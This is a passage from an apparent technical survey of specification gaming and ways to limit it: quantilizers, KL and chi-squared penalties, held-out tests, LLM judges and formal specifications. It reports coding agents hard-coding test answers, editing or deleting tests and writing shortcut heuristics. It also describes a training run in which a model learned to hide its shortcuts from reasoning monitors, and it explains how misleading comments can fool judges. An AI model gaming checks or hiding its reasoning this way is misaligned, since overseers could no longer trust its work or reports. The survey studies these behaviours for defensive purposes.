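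Let D(a) be the probability of candidate a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so drawing only from it multiplies the probability of each candidate inside it by 1/q. Candidates outside it get zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every candidate. If c(a) is the harm that a candidate does, and harm is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

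Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm would be, only that samples from the base distribution rarely cause it.

With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer picks the 1-in-10,000 exploit 1 percent of the time, even if it draws ten million candidates to find where the top 1 percent begins. Best-of-100 offers nearly the same protection, because drawing N candidates multiplies the probability of picking any one candidate by at most N. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as the simpler method. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version that acts like best-of-N up to a chosen limit and doesn't get worse as N grows beyond it.

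The drawback is that a quantilizer limits rare good solutions as strictly as rare exploits. If an excellent, legitimate solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the prior, a 1 percent quantilizer returns it at most 1 percent of the time. Lowering that percentage makes both rare good solutions and rare exploits more likely.

The guarantee also gives little protection if the base distribution is unsafe. In the toy boat language, the four shortest circling programs have a combined probability of 4 in 256, or 1.6 percent. They outscore the finishing program, so they fill the top 1 percent and the quantilizer always circles. Adding the "toCheckpoint" command makes finishing more likely than circling, but it doesn't help because circling still has a probability of 1.6 percent. The guarantee helps only if the total probability of all exploits is far below q. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent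 of Gray Swan's test runs. If cheating always scored highest, a 1 percent quantilizer over those runs would pick a cheat 80 percent of the time.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A 10 percent quantilizer allows a tenfold increase in expected harm, but using one at each of six steps allows a millionfold increase. The allowed increase compounds in the same way when an evolutionary search keeps the best tenth of its programs in every round. Choosing a whole program once avoids this compounding, unlike choosing every action separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but requires the harm from each decision to be independent of the others.

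*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In Video Pinball, for example, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy score and trained networks to imitate the best ones. In all three games, these quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the proxy.

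Imitating all the human games was a harder baseline to beat. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The reason may be a shortage of examples, since the top 1 percent of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper.

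### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually set a softer limit. They start from a base policy π₀, such as a model trained to imitate human text, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the new policy π moves away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the prior π₀, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/β), where R(a) is the proxy reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating the prior with the reward as evidence.

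If the 1-in-10,000 exploit earns 1 point more than everything else and β is 0.2, the formula multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the policy chooses it 1.5 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy chooses the exploit 69 percent of the time. Doubling the exploit's lead has the same effect as halving β. A quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on how much the exploit earns.

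KL divergence is also an average, so a policy can stay within a KL limit while greatly raising the probability of one candidate. If the base distribution picks the exploit 0.01 percent of the time, a 1 percent quantilizer picks it 1 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence could pick it 57 percent of the time.

#### Rare exploits with huge rewards

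Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

The following numbers are illustrative and not from their paper. Suppose the base policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail). A new policy exceeds t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward is between 1 and 1.5 points higher than the base policy's in every row.

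| Reward from the exploit | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Over 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy keeps its gain even as the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no β is large enough to prevent the exploit, and the true reward need not improve at all.

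By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for mediocre outputs, so strong optimisation selects mediocre outputs.

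They tested two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, and the rewards looked light-tailed. An automated search found some high-scoring nonsense, but a policy that used the best of it 1 percent of the time would have been about 13 nats from the base model and gained less than 0.03 points. The researchers doubt that real errors are independent, because earlier experiments by Gao and others found that the true reward falls under heavy optimisation. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training works as well as it does.

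A reward with an upper limit, such as the share of tests a program passes, rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A game score or a measured speed-up may have no limit, and a single exploit can then score far above ordinary play, as when exploiting a bug in Q*bert yielded nearly a million points.

#### Imitating a trusted policy

Developers seldom have a fully trusted policy to stay close to, only a model that imitates trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that a policy kept close to such a model can still depart from what those people would do.

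Their proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the people's past actions and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Any program that has predicted the people well has a longer version, with an added clause that makes it maximise reward once some event has happened. If the event has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions, so the data provide no evidence against the longer one. If the clause takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the longer version 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original, even if the people would never behave that way. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward for the rest of its life, while departing from the imitator by a total of about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

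More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build and an agent that can find a nearly optimal policy, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

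With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5 points. Short turns also left room for more replies. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence and continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

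An allowance of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. The experiment doesn't test the theory's proposed link between high reward and short programs, since silence is simple for other reasons.

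One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. An agent that stays close to this imitator will, with high probability, stay at least as close to the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version.

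*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates a model's answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it. The method does not limit how far the model moves from the prior. In the paper's experiments, it prevented models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests or to overwrite their evaluation code.

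### Penalising unusual states

A small change in each action can add up to a large change in the outcome. In the insulin task from Pan and colleagues, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares two policies by how often they visit each state and take each action there.

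They also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which squares each of the new policy's frequencies, divides it by the base policy's, adds up the results and subtracts 1. It penalizes rare extremes much more than KL divergence does. For the heavy-tailed exploit above, χ² rises from about 10 to 1,000 as the KL divergence falls from 0.37 to 0.01.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let P and T be the improvements in proxy and true reward over that policy, measured in standard deviations. Then

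T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and P is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.375 standard deviations. The bound assumes that the new policy only does things that the base policy has some chance of doing.

The researchers tested the penalties on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on the tomato-watering gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

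| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. They differ in the divergence they use (KL or χ²) and in whether they compare actions or visits. A χ² penalty on actions did about as well as a KL penalty on actions in every task, so most of the improvement came from comparing visits. In the epidemic task, even the penalty on visits achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain over the base policy. In the chatbot test, a single reply is one action with no later states, so penalties on actions and visits are the same, and χ² did only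 slightly better than KL.

In a direct follow-up, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that these results are for the best penalty strength of each kind, and that choosing it required the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. They also found that the trained policies still visited states that the base policy never visited. The method estimates the divergence with a second network, which had received too little training to detect these visits. Training it longer greatly reduced them.

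Their own method assumes the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r and trains the policy to do well on it. This gives a tighter bound, which in the example above guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.375. The resulting policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but a designer still has to guess r.

### Similar programs can behave differently

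A designer who has a trusted program might let the search make only small edits to it. This limits the text of the program but not its behaviour. Here is the finishing program from the toy boat race with one line added at the end:

```
forever:
    if wallAhead:
        if wallLeft: turnRight
        else: turnLeft
    else: forward
    turnLeft
```

With the extra line, the boat in open water moves forward, turns left and repeats, so it circles through the targets. The line takes only 4 bits, so a limit on edits could still allow it. GenProg's deletions in real code were also small edits that gamed the specification. A limit on edits can also rule out a harmless rewrite that changes every line without changing what the program does.

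A KL penalty on a model that writes programs is a different kind of limit. It restricts how far the frequency of each program, and therefore of each behaviour, can move from the base model's. It has the weaknesses of any KL penalty, and it does not limit how much one program's behaviour can differ from another's.

Comparing how often policies visit each state works for programs because it ignores their text. On the grid boat race, an honest policy spends equal time in all eight cells of the ring, while the back-and-forth trick uses only two, so the χ² divergence between their visits is 3. Both earn the same visible reward, so even a tiny penalty on this divergence would make the honest laps score higher. In CoastRunners, the exploit scored 20 percent more than human players, so the penalty would have to outweigh that lead. In both games, the designer needs examples of honest play, and the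 state description must include whatever the exploit changes. If it leaves out the files that hold the test results, for example, a program can alter them without adding to the penalty.

The comparison also covers only what a program did when it was run. A clause that takes effect only after a new event, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' proof, does not change any visit before that event.

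## Reading and checking the programs that search finds

A readable language may lead the search to produce fewer exploits, or it may only make exploits easier to notice. Suppose a program search and a neural search each return an exploit in 10 percent of runs, and reviewers spot 90 percent of the exploits written as code but only 30 percent of those in network weights. Per 100 runs, they report nine exploits from the program search and three from the neural search, so program search looks three times as prone to gaming. But after the reviewers discard these, about 1 percent of the remaining programs are exploits, compared with about 7 percent of the remaining networks.

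### A checking procedure

Someone who has a winning program can check it like this:

1. Run it on held-out tests and compare the result with its score in the search.
2. Read the code.
3. Remove one part at a time and rerun both sets of tests, to see which parts earn the score.
4. Repair the evaluator so that any exploit no longer pays.
5. Search again, and check the new winner on fresh held-out tests.

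The first step depends on having enough tests. An exploit that gives wrong answers in 10 percent of cases will pass ten random held-out tests 35 percent of the time, but will pass fifty only 0.5 percent of the time.

Held-out tests can catch exploits that a reader would miss. Suppose the task is to return the nth prime number, and the visible tests ask for the first three, which are 2, 3 and 5. This one-line program passes:

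```
return (n*n - n + 4) / 2
```

The program contains no table of answers and no check for a particular input, so a hurried reader might mistake it for a real formula. It returns 8 instead of 7 for n = 4, so one held-out test shows that it is wrong.

Deleting parts of a program and rerunning it helps when the code is too long or too odd to follow. In the toy boat race, deleting the extra "turnLeft" from the altered finishing program lowers the game's score but gets the boat to the finish, which identifies that line as the exploit. If deleting a part changes nothing, the part may be dead code, it may run only after an event that the tests don't include, or another part may duplicate it.

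If the bad program is discarded but the evaluator isn't repaired, the evaluator still rewards the exploit, and the next search may find it again. One repair may not be enough, as Qi and colleagues found when they gave GenProg better tests. Once a held-out test becomes part of the evaluator, the search optimises against it, so the last step needs new held-out tests.

### Comparing tests with judges

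Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark that makes gaming easy, to compare ways of detecting it. It has 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each one, a coding agent gets ten minutes in a folder with the problem statement, a blank solution file, the visible tests with their answers, and the script that runs them. The agent can read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers hold back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

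They sort bad behaviour into three classes. An agent can hard-code the tests' answers, by writing them into the solution or reading them from the test file. It can modify the tests or the script. Or it can write a heuristic that handles many of the tests without solving the general problem. Claude Code wrote one heuristic that worked out the answer properly for up to three items and printed 0 for anything larger. It explained in a code comment that most of the large test cases probably had the answer 0.

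The researchers count hard-coding and most changes to the test files as reward hacking, but they treat heuristics as a milder fault because one may be an honest best effort. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred on the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
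| Wrote a heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. One test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), although the first number could have been any positive whole number. Codex hard-coded tests on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. An honest solution would be unlikely to pass some of these tests, so fixing them should remove much of the gaming.

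To compare the detection methods, Gabor and colleagues manually reviewed the submissions that any method had flagged. The next table covers the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 11 of which were reward hacking. (The paper gives the total as 12, but its results for each agent and its counts for each judge imply 11.) A judge here is a language model that reads the problem and the final solution and decides whether the solution is legitimate.

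| Method | Reward hacks caught, out of 11 | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 | 6 |
| Detecting edits to test files | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 |

The held-out tests flag a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. They missed five hacks, two because they also passed the hidden tests and three because they failed visible tests. They also flagged six submissions that were not hacks. Three of these were heuristics, and the other three were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or did not handle an unusual case, each failing only one hidden test.

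Three more of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, visible and hidden. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original ones, so they had the same gaps. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, so they are less likely to have the same gaps as the visible tests.

Neither Codex nor Claude Code edited the test files, so edit detection flagged nothing for them. It flagged six cases with Gemini, but none of those edits turned a wrong answer into a pass. In five, the agent had passed the tests and then deleted them, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, the agent had changed the test script and removed its time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script.

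The judges did best overall, but the evidence is weak. On the problems with sound tests, several judges caught every hack, but there were only four hacks to catch. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. The researchers checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged, so they may have missed some hacks.

The two programs GPT-5 missed were written to satisfy a faulty test. The judges didn't see the tests, so this code may have looked like an honest mistake. Showing them the tests might help. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which judges did substantially worse on bugs from real software projects than on contest problems.

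A judge's errors matter more when it filters programs during a search than when it checks only the winner. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of legitimate submissions and missed roughly one hack in six. If a search produced 1,000 programs, including ten exploits that outscored everything else, a judge with those error rates would flag about eight exploits and ten legitimate programs. The two remaining exploits would still have the highest scores, so the search would return one of them. If the judge instead examines only the winner, it has about a five in six chance of catching the exploit, and the designer can then repair the evaluator.

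### Comments that don't match the code

A search can also exploit a judge inside it. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that invents Python puzzles. ACES picks a combination of programming skills, such as recursion and geometry, and prompts a language model to write a puzzle that requires them. It then prompts a model to label the skills that the puzzle actually needs. ACES files each puzzle under its labels and tries to fill as many skill combinations as possible.

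In early experiments with ACES, the model wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed all the requested skills. The labelling model relied on these descriptions, so it labelled easy puzzles with rare combinations of skills. ACES then picked these puzzles more often as examples for writing new ones, which spread the misleading descriptions further.

Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model write the description separately, without reference to the requested skills. The labelling model was then given the puzzle, a solution and this new description, although Dharna and colleagues say it was given only the code. In both accounts, it was no longer given the claims of the model that wrote the puzzle.

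The labels still weren't fully reliable. On 60 puzzles that the researchers labelled by hand, 71 percent of the model's labels were right, and it found 75 percent of the skills it should have found. To check that the puzzles varied, the researchers also measured diversity with two other models that ACES hadn't used in its search, and ACES still produced more varied puzzles than the baseline methods.

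They also point out a possible exploit that they never observed. ACES rates a puzzle as harder the less often a model solves it, but discards the puzzle if all 50 attempts fail. A puzzle that accepts every answer with a probability of 1 in 50 would usually look extremely hard, and it would avoid being discarded about 64 percent of the time. Unlike a false description, this exploit would have to appear in the code that runs.

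Comments and names don't affect what a program does, so a search can change them freely to satisfy a judge. A designer can test for this by deleting the comments, replacing the names with neutral ones, and asking the judge again. If the verdict changes, the judge was relying on the comments or names. They can also mislead a human reader, as when a function called "sort" returns an empty list.

### Training a model's reasoning to look innocent

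Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

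During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

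In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run.

A penalty can have this effect without targeting suspicious words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to game their tasks while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so innocent-sounding reasoning kept the trained model closer to the original.

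The Google result is only indirect evidence about what would happen if a search penalised suspicious code, because it concerns reasoning text, which may not match what a model does. For example, a model can write that it will sort a list and then return an empty one. A program does what its code tells it to do, so a compiler that looks up stored answers must contain those answers or some way to reach them.

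Such a penalty could still fail, because the same exploit can take many forms. A judge that rejects tables of answers would remove a table of the first three primes but might accept a formula that gives the same three numbers. If the search optimises against the judge, it will favour whichever exploits the judge misses. Repairing the tests is safer, since adding a fourth prime to them makes both the table and the formula fail.

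### Proving that a program has a property

Tests check a program in some situations, while formal verification proves that it has a stated property in every situation the proof covers. The proof is easiest for small programs with few branches. For example, Verma and colleagues' accelerator program has only two target engine speeds, 0.44 and 0.40. A person can prove that it never sets a target above 0.45 by checking only those two numbers, even though there are infinitely many possible sensor readings.

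A decision tree works the same way, with one case for each path through its questions. A neural network is harder to check because its units combine in so many ways. If each of 100 units can be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, although verification software can rule out many of them at once.

Proving something about the outcome also requires a mathematical model of the environment. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used one for a toy version of Pong, training a decision tree to imitate a neural policy and proving that the tree never loses. But if the model is wrong, the proven result may not hold in the real environment. Feldt's faulty aircraft simulator could count a huge force as zero, so a proof based on it could have shown that a program never overloads the aircraft when braking, even if the program would tear it apart.

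The proof also covers only the property that someone stated. In the toy boat race, the circling program returns to its starting position after four repetitions, so checking four cells is enough to prove that it never hits a wall in open water, but the boat still never finishes the race. A proof that the boat reaches the finish would rule out circling, but the designer must first state the true objective. This is easy for a boat race and much harder for a program such as a compiler.

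### Specifications that allow too much

A formal specification defines what a program must do in a form that a computer can check. If a language model writes both the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easy by writing a specification that any program would satisfy.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list. The specification "ensures true" passes verification because every program satisfies it. A more informative one requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but it would still allow a program to return 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

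To measure this weakness, the researchers run the program on sample inputs and change its outputs to wrong ones. They call each input with its wrong output a spectest, and a good specification should reject it. For the list above, the right output is 5, and the wrong ones include 3, 14 and 100. The weak specification rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. Requiring the result to be in the list rules out those two.

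A model earns a reward of 0.05 for producing usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 more for the share of spectests that its specification rejects. Under this formula alone, "ensures true" would earn 0.50 without rejecting any spectests, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications. They also give zero reward if the model changes the program or tells the verifier to assume a fact without proving it.

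One experiment tested the main parts of the reward on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the full reward, the model's specifications rejected 22.2 percent of the spectests on average, compared with 19.1 percent without the reward for spectests. Removing the verification requirement instead raised the figure to 29.4 percent, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to reject wrong outputs without making sure that its specifications fitted the program.

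Specifications written by people can also be too weak. One program in the study searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The dataset's reference specification requires that a matching item exist if the answer is yes, but places no condition on the answer no, so a program that always answers no would satisfy it. A search for the shortest program that meets this specification would probably return that program. The model trained with spectests produced a specification that covered both answers and rejected all eight spectests for this program.

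Even a specification that rejects every spectest describes only what the program does, which may differ from what its designer wanted. The spectests come from running the program, so if the program is an exploit, the exploit's outputs count as correct. An accurate specification of the circling boat would show that it returns to the same cell every four rounds. Reading this could help a person notice the exploit without working through the code, but the verifier would accept it.

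## What the restriction costs in capability

A restricted search may return a policy that games the specification less but is also less capable. The relevant loss is in performance on the true objective. A boat that finishes its race with fewer points than one circling the lagoon has lost only proxy reward, which the designer does not value in itself.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Gumin and colleagues ran several program searches and PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on their 14 games. Their simplest search tries every short program in turn. In their best one, agentic sketching, a coding agent writes the outline of a program and leaves a hole for the simple search to fill. Dividing each score by the simple search's score and averaging over 13 games (excluding football, where the simple search scored below zero) gives PPO about 1.56 and agentic sketching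 1.23. But PPO leads only because of the game of rapid button-pressing and another in which it runs into the same target several times in quick succession. Without those two games, PPO averages 0.63 and agentic sketching still averages 1.23. If the two behaviours are exploits, the restriction did not reduce capability overall, but if they are good play, it reduced capability a lot in those two games.

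The scoring also favoured the programs. Each score is the worst result over several random levels. The program searches selected programs by that measure, while PPO optimised its average score. In a game about avoiding cats, PPO averaged 3,031 points but scored 595 on its worst level.

Restricting the search to human-legible programs can reduce capability in three ways. The language may be unable to express a good policy, the search may fail to find one that the language can express, or a human prior may rule out a good policy because it looks odd.

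### Good policies the language cannot express

The language for these games contains a single number, 2.5, so the search can't tune a distance, a threshold or a delay to suit each game. The language also has no memory and no command for planning a route. In the maze game, the best program heads in directions that are open and lead roughly towards the goal. It gets out of narrow dead ends but, unlike a route planner, may stay stuck in wide ones, where the way out at first leads away from the goal.

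Even so, the program scored 8 on its worst level and PPO scored 2. PPO's network didn't have the language's limits on what it could express, but its training didn't find a better policy. A gap in the language reduces capability only if the alternative search would have found the policy that the language can't express.

A designer can look for such gaps before running a search by trying to write a good policy by hand. If an expert can't write one in the language, searching longer won't help, and the language needs another primitive.

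### Good policies the search does not find

A small change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour a little, so training can improve it gradually. A small edit to a program can change its behaviour completely or not at all. In the four-line Karel program that collects markers, replacing "frontIsClear" with "leftIsClear" can stop the robot before it takes a step, while replacing "move, move" with "repeat twice: move" changes nothing. Running one program therefore gives little information about similar ones, so a search has to run a great many.

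The number of candidate programs also grows very fast with depth. In an example from Gumin and colleagues, a toy language with one variable and one function of two inputs has 26 expressions up to four levels deep, 677 up to five and 458,330 up to six.

LEAPS, the system that Trivedi and colleagues built for Karel, tries to make this space smoother:

1. It trains one network to turn programs into vectors of numbers and another to turn the vectors back into programs, using 35,000 randomly generated programs. The training also places programs that behave alike close together.
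2. For a new task, it samples vectors around a starting point, decodes them and runs the resulting programs.
3. It moves to the average of the vectors whose programs scored best, and repeats.

In the Harvester task, where the robot has to collect a marker from every cell, LEAPS scored only half as much as deep reinforcement learning. The programming language can express a solution, so it doesn't explain the low score. Carvalho and colleagues reached 1.00 in the same language, with the same limits on program length, by using simple hill climbing on the code itself. Trivedi and colleagues, who developed LEAPS, explained the score by saying that a Harvester program is longer and more complex than most of the programs LEAPS had trained on.

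The table gives average scores on six Karel tasks, where 1 is a complete solution. The last column shows HIPO, a later system from *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | Deep reinforcement learning | LEAPS | Hill climbing on code | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
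| OneStroke | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Seeder | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Snake | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Deep reinforcement learning looks much stronger than LEAPS on four of the six tasks, but it scores higher than hill climbing only on Snake, by a margin well within the noise. The neural scores may understate what deep reinforcement learning can achieve, because Lelis's group raised neural scores to 1.00 on other Karel tasks by choosing the network's inputs carefully.

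Carvalho and colleagues also examined why the smoother space didn't help. They changed random programs up to ten times in a row and measured how long the robot's actions matched those of the original program. Plain code did about as well on this measure as the space LEAPS had trained to have this property, but hill climbing got stuck less often in plain code. For hill climbing to progress, neighbouring programs must behave alike and some of them must also earn more reward.

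People can recover part of this loss by editing the programs by hand, which they can't do with a network's weights. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to edit LEAPS programs for three tasks. Three edits raised the average reward by 97 percent, and five raised it by 125 percent.

HIPO is a method for tasks too long for one short program. It finds three to five short programs that work well together, then trains a neural network to choose which one to run next. On five tasks that take more than 3,000 actions, it scored higher than deep reinforcement learning every time. The smallest gap was 0.79 to 0.74, and the largest was 0.76 to 0.00. HIPO also beat hill climbing on four of the five tasks. A similar network that chose single actions instead of programs scored between 0.00 and 0.60.

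The drawback is that a reader can check each program but not the network that chooses their order. If the reward increased with every marker picked up, the network could exploit it by alternating between a program that picks markers up and one that puts them down, each harmless on its own. Lin and colleagues extract a diagram of the network's choices, which might reveal such a loop.

Agentic sketching, which combines a coding agent with a simple search, reaches longer programs without adding a network to the final policy. In 20 minutes per game, the simple search alone tested about two million programs of at most 30 symbols. The coding agent alone tested about 540 programs and averaged 76% of the simple search's score. The combination tested about 171,000, with outlines of up to 111 symbols.

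### Good policies that look wrong

In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now regard such moves as reasonable.

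AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the joseki, sequences of corner moves that people have refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. A search that had to stay close to human play would have missed these better sequences.

The limits that suppress exploits would also suppress moves like these. A quantilizer based on human games would limit the probability of move 37 as strictly as that of an equally rare exploit. AlphaGo also started by imitating human games, but its later training and its search during play could override that imitation.

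That freedom was safe in Go because the score measured exactly what the designers wanted, so a strange move that won was a good move. In CoastRunners, a strange policy with a high score could be a better racing line or a way to score points without racing.

A prior can't be used to distinguish exploits from legitimate strategies in general, because it depends only on the candidate, while being an exploit also depends on the true objective. In one of Gumin and colleagues' games, pressing a button makes cheese appear. The simple search found a program that circles the button, pressing it until the map is full of cheese, and only then collects the cheese. The researchers present this as a surprising and effective strategy. In another game, the same circling and pressing by PPO may be an exploit.

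The tokamak controllers had the same ambiguity. The promising one and the harmful one both used the coils unconventionally, and the physicists recognised that the second was harmful only after they ran it.

A language model can use the task description to predict what the designer wants, instead of judging a behaviour only by how common it is, so it might reject the circling boat and accept a bold move in Go. This can work for exploits that fail in an obvious way. A boat that never leaves the lagoon isn't finishing a race, and a program that edits its own tests is suspect in almost any task. But this checks the candidate against a guess at the true objective, and someone still has to check the guess. It also doesn't help much with a good policy that nobody has seen before. Expert players knew AlphaGo's objective exactly and still mistook its best-known move for an error.

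The coding agent in the cheese game had a strong human prior and missed the circling strategy, scoring 9 compared with 12 for the simple search. When the researchers showed it programs it had missed, it usually attributed the failure to framing the task too narrowly. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) likewise suggests that human biases in language models may keep the policies they write from far exceeding human ability.

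A designer can reduce this loss of capability by using the prior to decide which programs to inspect rather than which to discard. An unlikely program with an unusually high score warrants more held-out tests and a closer reading. If it passes, the designer keeps a program that a strict limit would have excluded.

### FunSearch and programs that build objects

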